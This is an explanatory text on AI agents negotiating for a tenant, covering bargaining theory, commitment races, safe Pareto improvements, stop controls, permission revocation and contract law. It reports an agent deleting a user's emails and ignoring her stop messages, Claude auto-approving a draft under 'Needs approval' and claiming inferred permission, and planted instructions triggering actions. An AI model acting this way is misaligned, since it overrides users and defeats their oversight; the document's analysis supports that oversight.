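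The bargaining range is where the two sides' win-sets overlap. A side with a small win-set is therefore less likely to reach a deal but can get better terms, as Ana did with her €1,300 limit. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a party breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator can't deliver because people at home refuse. The other side often can't tell which has happened. If Ana's agent agrees to €1,260 and Ana refuses, the landlord may suspect that she is only trying to get €1,240. Her agent will be more credible if she has usually approved its deals, but if she approves everything, the other side has no reason to fear her refusal.

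The US Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1974. After failing to ratify part of an earlier trade deal, it guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future deals to reassure other countries that it wouldn't rewrite them. Ana could do the same by commenting on drafts during the talks, then only accepting or rejecting the final lease.

Approval at the end can also save deals that fixed instructions would exclude. In an example from Putnam, 45% of voters would accept only agreement A, 45% would accept only agreement B, and 10% would accept either but prefer B. Either agreement would pass a yes-or-no vote with 55%. But if the voters had to choose one beforehand, they would tell their negotiator to insist on B, and there would be no deal if the other side could accept only A.

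Companies face a related problem when several departments have to approve a contract. Putnam warns that if each group sets its side's position on the issue it cares about most, the other side will almost certainly reject the package. A supplier might accept the lawyers' terms on liability or the finance department's terms on payment, but not both. So the last word should belong to someone who can trade one for the other.

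### What the right to withdraw costs

The landlord loses very little if Ana refuses a lease within an hour, but he may lose a month's rent if he has turned other tenants away while waiting for her. Suppose her agent agrees to a 12-month lease that she can still cancel. The landlord thinks there is a 20% chance that she will cancel, by which time he will have lost €1,200 by holding the flat for her.

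Let q be the probability that she withdraws, and let the gain be what the whole lease would bring him above his floor. He should accept only if

(1 − q) × gain ≥ q × loss

Dividing both sides by 1 − q gives

gain ≥ q × loss / (1 − q) = 0.2 × €1,200 / 0.8 = €300

Over 12 months that is €25 a month, so his lowest acceptable rent rises from €1,150 to €1,175. If the agents still settle halfway between his minimum and €1,400, Ana pays €1,287.50 a month instead of €1,275, or €150 more over the year. The freedom to cancel is worth the higher rent if she values it at more than €150.

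The landlord's minimum rent rises faster as he thinks Ana is more likely to cancel. A 5% chance adds about €5 a month, while a 50% chance adds €100. Above about 71%, no rent that Ana would pay is worth the risk to him. He may also have to judge her by how often other tenants' agents back out, in which case reliable tenants pay higher rent because of unreliable ones.

Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because it lets them make promises that others can rely on. Ana can make her promise more reliable in several ways. The table again uses invented figures and assumes the chance of withdrawal stays at 20%.

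| Arrangement | What Ana pays | Landlord's lowest rent |
|---|---|---|
| She can cancel for free during the month he holds the flat | Nothing directly | €1,175 |
| She leaves a €1,200 deposit and loses it if she cancels | €1,200, but only if she cancels | €1,150 |
| Her right to cancel expires after three days, each of which costs him €40 | Nothing directly | €1,152.50 |
| She buys the option to cancel during the month | €240, whether or not she cancels | €1,150 |

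The €240 fee for the option equals the landlord's average loss, 0.2 × €1,200. A deposit also makes the tenant less likely to cancel, because she would cancel only to avoid something worse than losing €1,200. Once she has bought the option, its fee doesn't discourage her from cancelling, so the landlord may charge more for it if he expects tenants with options to cancel more often. An expiry date is the cheapest solution if three days are enough for her to decide. Local law may limit what a landlord can charge before a lease begins.

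Companies that trade repeatedly can also divide a deal into parts. Schelling noted that if two parties take turns making small contributions, neither has to risk more than one at a time. A buyer's agent could order one month's supplies and renew the order if all goes well. But a supplier that has to buy a new machine for the job will probably want a longer commitment.

### Giving an agent different goals from one's own

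People can also bind themselves by choosing an agent whose goals differ from their own, which economists call strategic delegation. In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. An owner who wants profit may do better by paying the manager for revenue, because the manager will then sell more, and a competitor who knows this will produce less.

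Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of €30 per unit, and the price in euros is 150 minus the total number of units they sell.

| What the managers earn bonuses for | Units sold | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at both firms | 40 and 40 | €70 | €1,600 and €1,600 |
| Revenue at one firm, profit at the other | 60 and 30 | €60 | €1,800 and €900 |
| 80% revenue and 20% profit at both firms | 48 and 48 | €54 | €1,152 and €1,152 |

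An owner gains €200 by being the only one to reward revenue. But if both owners choose their best bonus scheme, each earns less than if neither had rewarded revenue (last row). Buyers benefit from the lower price. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell similar products and compete by setting prices, owners instead prefer managers who keep prices high, so buyers lose.

Ana could try strategic delegation by telling her agent that she cares more about the rent than she really does. The agent would then bargain harder over the rent, but it would also make worse choices for her, such as the two-year lease that the wrong weights favoured earlier. Giving the agent a separate limit on the rent is safer than giving it false preferences.

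The strategy also depends on what the other side can see. Michael Katz examined secret contracts in 1991, and Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied this visibility problem in 1997. If the landlord's agent doesn't know about Ana's €1,300 limit and makes a final offer of €1,325, she loses the flat, and the limit hasn't lowered the rent. Secret renegotiation causes similar trouble. Ana can publish her instructions and then secretly change them, so the landlord has little reason to believe them.

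A signed mandate could prove to the landlord's agent that Ana has authorised €1,300, but not that she won't authorise €1,350 tomorrow. A program could make her limit more credible by letting her lower it immediately but raise it only after two days. That would resemble Schelling's board that can't meet, except that she could still stop her agent at any time. The risk is that she might decide to pay more for the flat and lose it while she waited.

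### When both sides rush to commit

The landlord can also commit in advance. Suppose Ana's agent can commit irrevocably to pay no more than €1,200, and the landlord's agent can commit to accept no less than €1,350. If only one of them commits, the other does best to accept. The side that committed then gets a rent €200 a month better than its limit, and the other side gets one €50 better than its own. If neither commits, they settle midway between their limits, and each gains €125. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, they don't reach an agreement.

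Let p be the probability that the landlord's agent commits. Ana's average gain is then

committing: (1 − p) × 200

waiting: p × 50 + (1 − p) × 125

Committing is better for her whenever p is below 60%. The landlord's agent faces the same calculation, so in one stable result each agent commits 60% of the time. They then sign no lease in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of negotiations. Each side gains €80 a month on average, compared with €125 if neither could commit.

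Schelling described the same danger for people who commit by letter, since each may sign before the other's letter arrives. He added that someone known to be unreachable may have an advantage, because no one can deter them with a message. An agent could copy this by ignoring incoming messages until it has committed, but this would also prevent its principal from stopping it.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to very capable AI systems. Agents that care only about consequences will give way to commitments they know about, so each gains by committing first and therefore commits before it has thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

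Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that AI systems could commit more firmly than people by changing their own code, and could prove their commitments more easily. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence would avoid them, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposed solution might keep slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

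More capable agents won't necessarily avoid deadlock. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that there may be no single rational way to negotiate, so even extremely capable agents could make incompatible demands.

The stakes in Ana's case are far lower, because a deadlock would lose her one flat. A rental platform could reduce the risk further by making commitments binding only after an hour, giving both sides time to withdraw incompatible ones. But each side might then wait for the other to back down.

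### Making a deadlock less harmful

Even if neither side will change its demands, the two can agree beforehand to make a clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody can end up worse off, however the agents would have negotiated without it.

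In the main example, two countries want the same desert because it contains oil, and each lets a commission decide what to do. A commission can demand the desert or hold back, and can do either with or without an army. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so by default both have one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

The two parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can jointly tell them not to raise armies, so that rival demands do no harm. The parliaments also tell the commissions to treat rival demands as if they were as bad as war.

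| What the commissions do | Result with armies | Scores the commissions use without armies | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions are scored as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes.

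Ana and the landlord could similarly agree that if their agents deadlock, the lease goes ahead at €1,275, but that both agents must negotiate as if a deadlock still meant no lease. In the example where each agent commits 60% of the time, this would raise each side's average gain from €80 to €125 a month.

If the agents took the €1,275 fallback into account, each would do better by committing every time, because a clash would no longer mean losing the deal. All their negotiations would then end at €1,275. Ana would be worse off if her agent had usually been committing first and getting her the flat for €1,200.

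*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls a similar arrangement renegotiation. Each side uses a program that switches to a better outcome if the original programs would have clashed and the other side's program also switches.

Two sides may be unable to skip the talks by agreeing on a rent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each side may expect to win the negotiation, or pretend to, so no fixed result looks better to both. They show that side payments can help. In one version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each gets −9 if they crash. With payments and a lottery between crashing and swerving, the drivers can replace this with a game that has the same structure but a worst result of −2 each. Every other outcome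 is at least as good for both as before, so the change is a safe improvement. In their experiments with randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially more common.

All of this rests on strong assumptions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, each side can see the other's instructions, the instructions are binding, and they apply only if both sides have given matching ones. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. The agents must also never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and must play two games with the same structure in the same way. That last assumption is doubtful for language models, because an agent that has read about the €1,275 fallback may bargain differently even if it is instructed not to.

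A party might also refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, lists several reasons in its 2026 research agenda. One side may fear that the other will demand more because a deadlock has become less harmful, or that it will opt out and bargain harder. The two sides may also want different improvements. If Ana wants the fallback to be €1,225 and the landlord wants €1,325, they are bargaining over the rent again.

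One possible response to the fear of higher demands is to take part only if the other side would have made the same demands anyway. But this requires knowing what that side's agent would have done in a negotiation that never happened, which would be very hard to verify for a language model.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that human control could prevent some safe improvements. These require an AI system to adopt a new goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of what its principal cares about. A rule against changing goals without human approval would block this if the system couldn't reach anyone, so the group suggests an exception for that case. The exception seems unwise for Ana's agent, because she can approve a fallback before the talks begin, and the agent might wrongly conclude that she is unreachable.

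### Which commitments to reserve

Ana has good reason to sign any deal herself, as long as she answers quickly and doesn't reopen the terms. She should also decide whether her agent may make a final offer that it can't take back. If it commits to paying no more than €1,200, she could lose a flat at €1,250 that she would gladly have taken.

A tenant's agent shouldn't be able to raise her rent limit, and she may bargain better if she can't raise it quickly either. She should also approve any fallback or arbiter that could settle the rent without her.

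Small payments for more time are easier for Ana to delegate, because she can cap them. On the figures above, holding the flat for three days costs the landlord an average of 0.2 × €120 = €24. Ana could let her agent spend up to €30 on a hold, which would give her time to read the lease for much less than the €150 that a month-long right to cancel adds to her rent.

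## How is an agent's permission withdrawn, and what can no longer be undone?

A hold gives Ana time to think about one lease, but she may want to stop her agent altogether, for instance because it has started bidding on flats she hates. She can tell it to stop, or take away its access to her email, signature and money. An instruction works only if the agent recognises it as an order to stop and obeys, while removing access doesn't depend on what the agent understands.

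### An inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails. Willison (2026), quoting her posts and describing her screenshots, reports that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept running commands to delete more. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ended the processes there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though an AI system wrote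 that summary.

Yue said the method had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of the conversation to make room for new material. Her instruction to wait got lost in the process.

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why Yue's later messages failed. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw had a built-in command, "stop". None of her messages consisted of that word alone. OpenClaw 2026.2.24, released within days, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop commands, according to its release notes. The program still reacts only when such a phrase is the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might still fail. People shouldn't have to guess the right words in an emergency, even though Yue called the episode a rookie mistake.

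Afterwards the agent promised to save Yue's request as a permanent rule. A saved rule survives compaction, but it works only if the model follows it. Yue would have been safer if the agent had been able to read her email but not delete it. Failing that, it would have helped if she could have withdrawn the agent's access using her phone, because the mail server could then have refused the next deletion whatever the agent remembered.

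### What a stop button stops

Most agent software has some kind of stop control outside the model, but it may not stop everything. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all six, some actions could still take effect after the user paused or cancelled the run, or after it timed out. Five could ask for approval before an action, and in all five another action from the same step could go ahead while the user was deciding. For example, Ana's agent might send her payslips to a landlord while she is deciding whether to approve the lease, and the landlord would still have them if she refused it.

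In more realistic tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time, which avoids this problem, but planted instructions could reliably trigger it. Khan judges each action by its commit point, after which the software can't undo the action by itself. An email passes that point when the program hands it over for delivery.

A stop is even less certain when another system is doing the work. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks and protocols. Under A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, an agent attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. Under MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The framework CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and steps. A2A and MCP could hardly guarantee a stop, since a remote service may have passed the commit point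 before the cancellation arrives.

Stopping an agent should also withdraw its unanswered approval requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a failure in which a request stays on the screen after the user presses Stop, and a late click on "Allow" then runs the step. Ana might stop her agent at noon, then at six find its old request to sign a lease, assume it is new and approve it. Another failure is telling the model that the user denied the request when she only pressed Stop. If Ana later restarts the agent, it may avoid a flat that she never turned down.

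### How to take access away

Software usually gets access to a service through a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. The simplest way to limit a token is to let it expire. Suppose Ana's bank gives her agent a token that lasts ten minutes. The agent has to ask for a new one before the time runs out, so Ana can revoke its access by telling the bank to refuse, without having to reach the agent or any shop. But the agent can keep using its current token for up to ten minutes.

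To close that gap, a service can check the token with its issuer at each use. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, sets out a standard way to do this:

1. The agent presents its token to the service.
2. The service asks the issuer about the token.
3. The issuer reports whether the token is still active and what it allows.
4. The service carries out the request or refuses it.

If Ana revokes the token, the next check fails. Checking requires an extra exchange with the issuer for every use, and the issuer sees each one. The service also has to decide whether to accept a token when the issuer doesn't respond. Refusing is safer, but then a fault at the bank stops every customer's agent. If the service saves time by reusing a response for a minute, a revoked token may keep working for up to a minute.

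Ana can also put an intermediary between the agent and whatever it wants to use. She gives her agent a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the program holding her electronic signature, and she keeps the switch. When she turns the forwarder off, the agent still has its reference but can no longer use it to reach the signature program. Any other agent that received a copy loses access too. David Redell described this technique in 1974. It shows that a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that gives its holder access to something, can be revoked after someone else holds it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject the once common belief that this is impossible in *Capability Myths Demolished*.

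According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, earlier proofs that capability systems couldn't revoke access considered only who had access to what. That approach doesn't account for the forwarder, because everyone still holds the same references after Ana turns it off. With a separate forwarder for each service, she could stop the agent from signing but still let it search listings. Turning off a forwarder doesn't help if the agent has another way in, such as a saved password.

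### When the agent has passed its authority on

Suppose Ana has authorised a search agent and a negotiating agent. Both use the same document agent to prepare her papers, and the document agent uses a credit-check agent at another company. Now Ana withdraws the negotiating agent's permission to use the document agent.

Some systems would cut off everything further down the chain, including the document agent and the credit-check agent, even though the search agent still has Ana's permission to use them. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite mistake can occur if the negotiating agent was the only one using the document agent. Both agents further down should then lose their authority, but a system that tracks only one company's agents will miss the credit-check agent at the other.

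Their rule is to remove the withdrawn link, then follow the remaining links from the principal. Any agent that the links no longer reach loses its authority. The system has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If Ana withdraws the links to the document agent from both of her other agents, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find the other link still in place each time, so the document agent will keep its authority.

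Liu and colleagues tested the rule by replaying 500 runs of agent workflows. The rule kept 320 shared agents working when the simpler method would have cut them off by mistake. These were test workflows, so they don't show how often the problem comes up when real users withdraw permission.

The rule may also preserve more authority than Ana wants. If she withdraws the permission because she no longer trusts the document agent, she should revoke the agent itself, not just one link to it. VERA only determines who should lose authority, and another system has to communicate that decision.

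A revocation can appear complete without reaching every part of a task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The user gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token and sees the program close, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. The table adapts their comparison.

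| What the user sees | What it proves | What may still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation of the cancellation | A service accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Subtasks and actions the service has already prepared |
| The agent's program has closed | That one program has ended | Remote tasks, timers and queued messages |
| The token no longer works | The issuer rejects that token | Jobs that services have already accepted, and other tokens derived from it |

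Zhu and Wang propose first stopping the issue of new authority, then placing a barrier at every service where an action could take effect. Each service rejects anything that arrives after its barrier and accounts for anything it accepted before. A service that fails to reply never counts as stopped. The user is told that the authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that its status is unknown.

In the tests, a scheduled action still went through after a cancellation alone, and also after a withdrawal of authority without barriers. The services rejected it when the withdrawal was combined with barriers. The tests covered only a handful of constructed cases, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how it would perform across many companies. The method also works only with services that have registered for it, which a letting agency that receives offers by ordinary email probably won't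 have done.

### How much an agent can still spend

Suppose a café owner's agent orders supplies and can make a €200 deal every 100 seconds (invented figures). The owner revokes its permission just after it has received a token that lasts ten minutes. The agent can still make six deals before the token expires.

| Safeguard | Most the agent can still commit after revocation |
|---|---|
| A ten-minute token | 6 × €200 = €1,200 |
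| The same token with an unused total cap of €500 | €500 |
| A check with the issuer at each commitment | €200, for the deal already in progress |

If every deal costs €200, only two fit under the cap, so the agent can commit €400. It could reach €500 by adding a smaller deal. The €1,200 is also a worst case. If the owner is equally likely to revoke permission at any moment in the token's life, the agent has five minutes left on average, enough for three deals worth €600 in total.

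The check at each commitment, which looks best in the table, does nothing until the owner revokes permission. If she notices the problem after 30 minutes, the agent has already made 18 unwanted deals worth €3,600. Her total loss is €4,800 with the ten-minute token and €3,800 with the check, but at most €500 with a €500 cap in force from the start. A cap therefore matters most when nobody is watching, which is the normal situation when an agent negotiates for someone.

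The cap has to apply to the whole job. If each new token comes with its own €500 cap, four tokens over those 40 minutes would allow up to €2,000. A tight cap can block orders the café needs, and it doesn't limit what the agent discloses.

### What users can withdraw in practice

These mechanisms help only if products offer them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Eight came from peer-reviewed papers, 12 from preprints and one from an open-source project.

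Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. With those two, Ana couldn't withdraw a permission in the middle of a long negotiation. Another two updated their rules from the user's past answers and gave the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. If Ana once let her agent send her payslips to a landlord, such a system might treat that as permission to send them to every landlord.

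Michael and Roesner also looked for three qualities in the 21 systems. Twelve kept the user's effort low, for instance by letting her write rules in ordinary language or by predicting them from her request. Eleven expressed their rules in a formal language or model, and twelve enforced them deterministically. No system had all three qualities. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules. Michael and Roesner think combining all three is technically achievable, and two of the systems came close.

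They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's desktop agent Codex. They gave each agent some access where the product allowed it, assigned it tasks, then withdrew the access and tried the tasks again. Most commercial agents were better than the academic proposals at letting users change permissions over time, but the controls didn't always do what they appeared to do.

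Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action automatically. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, since somebody still has to send it. But no setting reliably made Claude ask, so users could prevent automatic approval only by blocking the tool.

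In Claude Cowork, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder from a session that already had it. A new session started without that access, but the old session still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

OpenAI's products handled permissions differently. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and they couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode worked in a remote browser with no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a visible setting for automatic review, which was off by default, but users could switch it only for all tools at once.

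Michael and Roesner could observe only how these products behaved, not how they work inside. Companies update such products often, so any of them may behave differently by now. Ana can check by using the researchers' method, which is to withdraw a permission, reopen an old session and ask the agent to do something that needs that permission.

### What revocation can't recover

Even perfect revocation can't undo what the agent has already done. If the landlord already has Ana's payslips, she can ask him to delete them but can't check that he has. If the agent has signed a lease, she can get out of it only if she has a right to cancel or the landlord agrees. If it has paid a deposit and the payment has settled, she has to get the money refunded. A landlord who doesn't know she has dismissed the agent may also be able to rely on what it says later, depending on the law.

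The landlord may also have acted on what Ana's agent told him, for example by turning away another tenant or buying the second bed the agent asked for. Withdrawing the agent's permission doesn't bring the other tenant back, so he may want compensation even if no one has signed anything.

When someone revokes an agent's access, it is easy to forget the offers the agent has already made. Suppose Ana's agent has made offers on three flats when she revokes its access. All three landlords may still accept. Ana therefore needs a list of open offers so that she can withdraw them, much as a proper stop withdraws open approval requests. It would be safer still if each offer expired after a day unless the agent renewed it.

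Stopping halfway can also cause harm, for example if the agent has given notice on Ana's current flat but hasn't yet signed the new lease. She should first block new commitments by turning off its access to her signature and bank account. She can then read the record of what it has done and finish or cancel each step herself.

### Keeping deals reversible for longer

A principal can avoid some of these losses if her agent's deals can be undone for a while. The table shows four ways to arrange this, using invented details.

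| Arrangement | Example | What Ana can still undo | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Her bank sets aside €200 for a desk, and the shop collects it on dispatch | The whole purchase, until dispatch | Ana can't spend the €200, and the shop can't sell the desk to anyone else |
| Conditional acceptance | Her agent accepts a lease on condition that she signs by Thursday | The whole lease | The landlord, who may lose other tenants |
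| Staged payment | A decorator earns €1,200 for four rooms and gets €300 after each | The rooms the decorator hasn't started | The decorator, who does up to €300 of work before each payment |
| Cooling-off period | Ana may return the desk within 14 days | The purchase, for 14 days | The shop, which gets back a desk it may have to sell for less |

The side that bears the cost may pass it on through the price, as the landlord did when Ana wanted a right to cancel. A shop that accepts many returns may raise its prices for all customers, including those who never return anything. Consumers in the European Union can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover home rentals, so Ana would have to negotiate a cooling-off period for her lease.

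Staged payment can shift the risk to either side. If Ana pays for each room in advance, she could lose €300 if the decorator doesn't turn up. A neutral third party could hold the €300 until the room is finished (escrow). This protects both of them, but the third party will probably charge a fee and may have to settle an argument about whether the room is finished.

Suppose the café owner's suppliers held each order for an hour, during which she could cancel it for €5. If she noticed the problem after 30 minutes, she could cancel all 18 orders and the one in progress for €95 (19 × €5) instead of losing €3,800. The cap would have limited her loss to €500, but would also have blocked useful orders on an ordinary day. She could combine a looser cap with the one-hour hold.

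The hold should lapse at the end of its term unless somebody confirms the deal. A free trial, by contrast, often turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels, which costs the most to people who forget about it. Revoking an agent's permission should also release every hold the agent made that its principal hasn't confirmed.

None of these arrangements works for information. Ana can only limit what she discloses by doing it in stages. Her agent could first send a statement from her bank that her income is at least three times the rent, and send her payslips only when she is ready to sign. If she revokes the agent's access before then, the landlord will know that she earns at least that much, but not her exact salary.

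## Who is bound by a deal that no human approved?

Revoking an agent's access prevents new deals, but the law determines whether Ana has to honour existing ones. Lawmakers in many countries start from the principle that a deal her software makes is her deal, even if she never saw it. Lawyers call this attribution, which means linking an act to the person who answers for it. A contract attributed to Ana may still be void, or she may have a right to cancel it.

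### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Minnesota's version of Section 14, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so the term covers a simple reordering script as well as a language model. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

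Section 10 of the model statute gives limited protection against errors. Suppose Ana orders 11 chairs instead of one from a shop's automated website, and the site gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can escape the order if she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the chairs and hasn't benefited from them. This rule covers a person's mistake in dealing with somebody else's program, so if Ana's own agent orders 11 chairs, she has to rely on the general law of mistake. The section also covers transmission errors. If both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting them and only Ana follows it, she can escape an error that the other side would have caught by following it.

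The general law of mistake rarely helps someone whose counterpart had no reason to notice the mistake. Singapore's highest court applied this law to trading software in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left hardly any competing offers, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades the next day. The court held, with one judge dissenting, that Quoine had no right to do so. The programs followed fixed rules, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. It found that he hadn't set the price to exploit a mistake he knew the buyers would make.

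That test works for fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to a language model. No programmer decides in advance what Ana's agent will offer for a particular flat, so it isn't clear whose knowledge a court would examine.

Companies are also responsible for what their software tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case concerned misleading information, not whether a contract had been made, but the airline's argument would presumably fail in a contract case too.

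### When the agent does something unexpected

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but it is the most detailed international attempt to deal with systems that can respond differently to the same input.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. Ana can't avoid attribution just because she didn't know about each step or the outcome surprised her.

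Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception for some surprises. The counterpart can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The user couldn't reasonably have expected the action.
- The counterpart knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose Ana's agent adds a zero and offers €14,000 a month for the flat. She couldn't reasonably have expected that, and the landlord should realise it, so he can't hold her to the offer. If the agent instead agrees to €1,390 a month for two years when Ana wanted one, the landlord has no reason to suspect a problem, so the exception doesn't help her.

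The same rule covers outside interference, including planted instructions. If the landlord's agent planted the instruction that produced the offer, he will have trouble claiming he thought Ana expected it. But if a third party hijacked her agent and the landlord had no way of knowing, the second condition isn't met and Ana bears the loss. The guide's general principle is that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces.

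The first condition could also become harder to meet as more people learn that language models make mistakes, because a landlord could more easily argue that Ana should have expected one. The guide tells courts to consider all the circumstances but doesn't resolve this.

### Why software isn't a legal agent

Lawyers have long had rules for people who make deals on someone else's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, defines agency as a relationship in which one person asks another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. Software isn't a person and can't agree to take on duties. The Restatement's comments therefore treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL)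 takes the same view of automated systems.

Courts may still borrow from the rules for human agents. Suppose Ana hires Marc to find her a flat and privately tells him to pay at most €1,400 a month.

Actual authority covers what Marc reasonably believes Ana wants him to do, based on what she has told him or done. He has actual authority to agree to €1,390 but not to €1,450.

Apparent authority depends on what the landlord reasonably believes because of something Ana said or did. If she writes to tell the landlord that Marc can settle the lease for her, a lease at €1,450 may bind her even though the rent is above her private limit. Marc's own claim to have authority isn't enough.

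Ratification means adopting an unauthorised act afterwards. Ana can accept the €1,450 lease once she knows the important facts, unless the landlord has already withdrawn. She has to accept the whole deal, so she can't keep the flat and reject the rent. She can also ratify by her conduct, for example by moving in and paying €1,450 without objecting.

Unlike an AI system, Marc can be held liable when something goes wrong. If he claims authority he doesn't have, the landlord can sue him, and so can Ana if his disobedience costs her money. He also owes her a legal duty of loyalty. An AI system has no money and owes no duties, so the loss falls on Ana or the landlord unless one of them has a claim against the company that provides the system.

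Treating software as a tool can also be harsher on Ana than agency law. Suppose Marc writes to a landlord she has never contacted and falsely claims that he may sign for her. Nothing she did led the landlord to believe this, so she normally owes the landlord nothing. If her software sends the same message, the landlord can argue that she set it to work and is responsible for what it does.

French law leaves a similar gap for a different reason. Under article 1984 of the Civil Code, a mandate gives another person the power to act for the principal and in her name, and the contract forms only when that person accepts. Ana's instructions to her AI agent therefore aren't a mandate. When the representative is human, article 1998 binds the principal only within the powers she gave, unless she ratifies what goes beyond them. Article 1156 adds an exception for a third party who legitimately believed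 the representative had the power to act, particularly because of what the principal said or did. A French court could apply these rules to software by analogy or treat the lease as Ana's own act, but article 1984 doesn't settle which.

### Three versions of Ana's lease

The differences matter most when an agent does something its principal has forbidden. The table assumes Ana has told the landlord that her agent can sign for her.

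| What happens | If the agent were human | With an AI agent | How settled the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| It signs at €1,390, within its mandate | The lease binds Ana | The lease binds Ana | Largely settled |
| It signs at €1,450, and the landlord couldn't see her €1,400 limit | The lease binds her if the landlord reasonably believed the agent could agree to it | The lease probably binds her, since €1,450 isn't an obvious mistake | Settled for people, argued by analogy for software |
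| It signs an hour after she revoked its authority, and nobody told the landlord | The lease binds her if the landlord still reasonably believed the agent acted for her | A court could reach the same result | Settled for people, open for software |

In the first version, Ana can't get out of the lease just because a better agent would have got her €1,250. Housing law may still invalidate particular terms or require the lease to take a certain form, as it would if she had negotiated in person.

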